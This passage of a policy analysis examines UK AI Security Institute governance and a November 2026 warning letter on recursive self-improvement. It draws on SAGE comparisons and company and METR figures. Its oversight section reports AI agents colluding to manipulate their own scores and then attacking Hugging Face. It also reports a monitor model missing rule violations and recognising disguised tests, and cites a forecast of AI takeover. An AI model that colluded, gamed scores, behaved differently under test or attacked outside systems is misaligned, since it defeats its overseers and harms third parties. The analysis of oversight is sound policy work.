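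It is less clear whether SAGE would meet. In October the government gave AISI and the NCSC the work on responding to AI agents, which suggests that ministers would turn to them first. It also warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies government normally plans for. A permanent team could start at once, while officials would need time to choose and convene SAGE's outside experts.

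AISI could not answer every question. If AI agents disrupted hospitals and power supplies, ministers would also need doctors and engineers to judge which services were most urgent. SAGE exists to combine advice from different fields, and AISI's specialists could take part in its meetings, as government experts did during Covid.

In an AI emergency, ministers could receive advice from AISI through the AI Taskforce and from SAGE through COBR, and have to reconcile it themselves. Hine recommended a single agreed statement after ministers had a similar problem in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The government could decide now who would write such a statement in an AI emergency.

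A warning about recursive self-improvement might come long before any emergency. SAGE would then be most useful as a second opinion, because outside scientists could examine AISI's evidence while there was still time to correct it. Companies might object to sharing confidential information with a larger group.

### The dispute over AISI's independence

Narayan told Parliament that AISI exists to base policy on "independent evidence". In an earlier answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base "to inform government decision making". AISI can be independent of the companies it tests, but it is part of the Cabinet Office, so it cannot be independent of government as a university is.

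The Institute's independence from AI companies is also limited. It advertises that its staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. It needs their experience because a few companies hold so much of the knowledge about advanced AI. But staff who move between testers and developers can create conflicts of interest.

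MPs have raised such a conflict elsewhere in government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). AISI was not involved in the case, but it needs experts from the same small group.

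The government once planned to give AISI a basis in law. In reply to a committee report on AI governance, it promised legislation to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that ministers planned to make companies' safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

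Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This makes sense for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can judge by its effects on patients. It works poorly for a model that a company uses privately to build its successor, because the risk arises before any customer uses the product.

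Byrne's committee returned to the question in November 2026 and said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It therefore considered the lack of legal powers over access a serious gap. It still wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, so its proposals would keep SAGE's division between advice and decision.

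The main difficulty with compulsory access is that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that might not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory, and the US government might again tell companies not to comply. Legal powers would strengthen AISI's position in negotiations, but it would still need cooperation from abroad.

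Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it do more research on verifying AI and set requirements for British companies that test AI systems. They think it could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. These changes would keep AISI useful if another government blocked its access, but they concede that developing the testing industry would take it beyond its present remit. AISI might also end up promoting businesses whose tests it may later have to criticise.

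*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path", because it keeps Britain in touch with the leading AI powers while calls for regulation grow. If AISI had enforcement powers, it might lose some of the goodwill that gives it access to the companies. That is a reason to give any power to block a model to ministers or a separate regulator, and leave AISI to provide the evidence.

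Legal access to AI models would not stop ministers from interfering with AISI's advice, so Parliament could also bar them from directing its content, as it has for the Climate Change Committee. It could also borrow from SAGE by adding a small panel of outside scientists with security clearance and no financial ties to AI companies. They could review AISI's most important findings and record any disagreement. It would be difficult to find enough people who met both conditions and understood the newest models, and the panel would have to finish each review within days to avoid delaying an urgent warning.

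## The AI Security Institute's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

In a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to control them. The letter is the closest thing to an AI milestone warning that British ministers are known to have received. Burnham quoted it to MPs the next day, and AISI published it that afternoon at his request.

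The directors wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), but they did not declare that it had begun. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, calls the growing use of AI in research "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, when the process needs no human intervention. By that definition the milestone was still ahead, because people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

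### The claims and the figures behind them

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quote the letter's conclusions. Its main claims are:

1. AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models", and there is evidence that this is accelerating development.
2. How far this will go is highly uncertain, including whether AI could build more capable AI without people.
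3. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm.
4. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence shows that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
5. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of a company reaching recursive self-improvement, may appear only once it is already under way.

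The directors were right to express more doubt about the third claim than the first, because the third is a forecast and the first describes the present. The fourth claim is that nobody has shown that safety techniques will work, which does not mean they will fail. The fifth matters most to a minister deciding when to act, because it implies that a government that waits for proof will probably be late. SAGE's modellers were in a similar position in March 2020, when their data were up to a week old, but they realised it only afterwards.

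ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, lists many of the figures behind these claims, though it misdates the letter's publication by a day. At the start of the year, for each day an OpenAI researcher worked, the researcher's AI agents did about half an eight-hour day of work. By the autumn they did almost six days' worth. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI had also placed its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, which it had not done with any earlier model.

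These numbers show how much work companies give to AI, which is easier to measure than what the work achieves. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to OpenAI's total as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train a model.

The directors also cited AISI's results on hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had once doubled every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months.

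### Why the directors doubted human control

The evidence on oversight was more concrete. About 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. An automated system flagged around 100,000 records of their activity, but people read only about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

If one in every thousand flagged records showed serious misconduct, there would be 100 such records, but someone who read 50 flagged records at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. Reviewers presumably improve their chances by starting with the most suspicious records, but they then depend on the automated system to rank the records well.

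As an automated monitor of another model's behaviour, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified. GPT-6.2 Astra also recognised AISI's own tests as tests 85% of the time, although the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in actual use.

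One failure had already happened in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

These findings are much better evidence of weak oversight than of any particular date for recursive self-improvement. Oversight could fail badly even if AI research were never fully automated.

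### What Burnham told MPs

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence for the first time to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Three days earlier, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, forcing it to take services offline. According to the House of Commons transcript, Burnham told the committee that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, and that he would have "something significant to say about AI" later in the session.

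Liam Byrne, whose committee had published its report on AI safety a fortnight before, then asked how the government would deal with AI that was advancing faster than people could make it safe. Burnham replied that the letter had arrived the previous day and read out two passages. When he quoted the directors' main conclusion, he included the words "highly uncertain". In 2020, ministers who said they were "following the science" had seldom told the public how unsure the scientists were.

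Burnham's language was stronger. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". But ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him telling MPs, "We're at the tipping point". The directors' conclusions fit the first version better. Burnham also told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

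He proposed that the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. It would rest on four principles, which he called guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
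- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. If the length of hacking tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about fivefold in the year before the summit.

At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. It could give AISI's advice the single point of entry into government that Vallance wanted for SAGE's advice. But the committee's job is to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, so it will also hear from ministers who want faster adoption.

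Burnham also gave AISI the new tasks of publishing details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offering its expertise to AI companies and other governments. The latest Budget had put another £500 million into AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The firmest commitments concerned cyberattacks. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack on the department and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. He also promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December and to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

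These measures were a sensible response to the attack, but they would not reveal whether AI was speeding up research inside a laboratory. Burnham asked companies to be transparent about this and to work with AISI voluntarily. He proposed independent checks as a principle for an international agreement but announced no British law to require them. The letter therefore led quickly to a public position, but not to new legal powers for AISI.

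That evening Downing Street published Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). MPs can compare what the government does next with this letter, the transcript and the directors' letter.

### Reactions to the letter

The early political reaction in Britain was fairly warm. Byrne noted that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the principles in the committee's own report. The Danish journalist Kristian Fischer-Nielsen wrote that the letter had raised eyebrows around the world (*De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, 2026). The article also described Britain's AI policy as more lenient than the rest of Europe's, so the warning is harder to dismiss as an excuse from a government that already wanted strict rules.

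The G20 plan faces an obstacle in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. ABC News contrasted Burnham's warning with the position of President Donald Trump, who wants America to win the AI race against China. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

ai-monitor took the letter as evidence that regulators start too late, since European rules mostly apply only once a company puts a model on the market. The blog saw no cause for panic, though it thought the letter should end the belief that people had this process comfortably under control.

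Sceptics had attacked the underlying evidence before the letter appeared. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) called the idea speculative and asked what exactly the "self" in it was. It also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company if they believe its AI will soon improve itself.

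AISI has no shares to sell, so this objection applies only to the company figures it used. Companies also have a reason to play down the acceleration, because governments might respond with regulation.

Other experts were far more alarmed than AISI or de Zoete and Burnikell. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and wanted developers to pause.

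### The letter compared with SAGE's advice

The public does not know whether Burnham asked AISI to write the letter. Downing Street said only that he had asked AISI to publish it. SAGE mostly answered questions from officials. If de Zoete and Burnikell wrote unprompted, AISI has the freedom that Andrew Morris valued in Scotland's advisory group. If Downing Street wanted a letter in time for the committee hearing, AISI was also helping to launch a policy. Either would be legitimate, but a sentence at the top of the letter saying who had asked for it would remove the doubt.

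The public waited one day for AISI's letter, compared with more than four months for the minutes of SAGE's first Covid meeting. However, Burnham chose to have the letter published on a day when it supported his announcement, and no law would have stopped him from keeping an unwelcome one private.

The directors stated their uncertainty openly, which SAGE often did not do in its minutes. But one reader could take "highly uncertain" to mean a 10% chance and another a 60% chance. When precautions cost a twentieth of the loss they would prevent, both figures justify acting. For a costlier step, such as halting the development of a model, the difference could determine whether to act. The directors would have helped Burnham more by giving a rough range and noting which evidence would change it.

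The letter has the same weakness on dissent as SAGE's minutes. The passages that Burnham and Self quoted express doubt but do not show whether AISI's specialists disagreed, so a reader cannot tell whether everyone was unsure or whether some expected rapid change and others very little. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a better format. It drew on an expert workshop in July 2025 and set out where the participants agreed and disagreed, which assumptions divided them, and what new evidence could help settle the question.

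The quoted passages also contain no threshold. The Covid alert level had an imperfect one, the 21-day test for level 5. Nobody can say how close AI must come to recursive self-improvement before ministers do more than they promised in November. The lack of a threshold makes the warning hard to disprove, which protects AISI from blame for a false alarm. It also protects ministers, because critics cannot point to a defined level at which they failed to act.

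The quoted passages contain only findings. Burnham set out the policy response, presenting the four guardrails as the government's position. SAGE was supposed to observe the same division. But Burnham then asked AISI to produce standards for the G20 to discuss, so AISI will now both explain the danger and propose options, two of the roles that Hine distinguished after swine flu. If the standards prove too weak, AISI may find it difficult to report this frankly.

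### What the companies and METR reported that autumn

Outsiders can check some of the letter's evidence because the companies had published similar figures themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the best access of any outside body whose findings were public. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. The estimate may not hold for research as a whole, because much of research consists of deciding what to try.

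According to Salvaggio, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with "substantial uncertainty". If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so other researchers cannot reproduce METR's estimate.

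Anthropic came closer than AISI to a formal declaration. Unlike the British government, the company has a defined threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, set out in its safety policy. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the definition. Warning early is prudent if clear evidence will come late, but outsiders are even less able to check an expectation than a measurement.

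OpenAI measured its agents' success on research tasks and found that they completed, without human help, almost half of those lasting several hours, according to ai-monitor. This share also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. It could fall because researchers had handed over harder work, even if the agents had improved, or rise because researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

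| Who reported it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on Anthropic | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast as before |
| Anthropic | Its own threshold for accelerated progress | Might meet it imminently, as of early November |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development led by AI | 26%, from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of several hours completed without help | Almost half |

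De Zoete and Burnikell were justified in writing that there was evidence of acceleration, particularly at Anthropic. The evidence for the rest of the industry was weaker, because OpenAI's figures did not show how fast its models were improving. None of these results shows that AI can develop its successor without people.

### Why infections are easier to count

In 2020 SAGE had too little data, but everyone agreed on what an infection was. Once the Office for National Statistics began to test a random sample of households, it could estimate how many people had the virus, and how wrong the estimate might be, without relying on anyone who stood to gain from the answer. AI research has no agreed unit comparable to an infection. The results in the table measure different things, so nobody can combine them into a single rate.

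The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose that AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would be twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. This calculation is too simple, because AI can also help people with their share of the work and run experiments that nobody had time for. But it explains how a company can hand most of its coding to AI and see little acceleration. It also means progress could speed up suddenly when AI takes over the last few tasks that hold everything else up.

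It is harder to tell whether the acceleration causes further acceleration. Suppose AI's research ability takes ten months to double, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is 0.9, the doublings take 10, 9 and 8.1 months and keep getting shorter until something such as a chip shortage limits them. If *r* is 1.1, they take 10, 11 and 12.1 months, and progress slows.

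In these three futures, the first two doublings would take 19, 20 and 21 months. A one-month measurement error would be enough to confuse them, though one leads to runaway growth and another to a slowdown. Covid cases doubled every few days in March 2020, so with good data SAGE could have observed several doublings within a month. An institute tracking AI might have to wait years to observe as many, and by then the fastest of the three futures would be well ahead of the others. This is one reason to take the directors' fifth claim seriously.

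Britain could improve its measurements without waiting for a perfect definition. Every leading developer could report the same few figures to AISI each month, such as how much computing power its AI agents used for research, which kinds of decisions still needed a person, and how long it took to reach a fixed level of performance. AISI could check samples of the underlying records and publish industry totals without revealing any company's methods. There are few leading developers, so AISI would need figures from all of them, whereas the Office for National Statistics could invite households at random and manage without those that refused.
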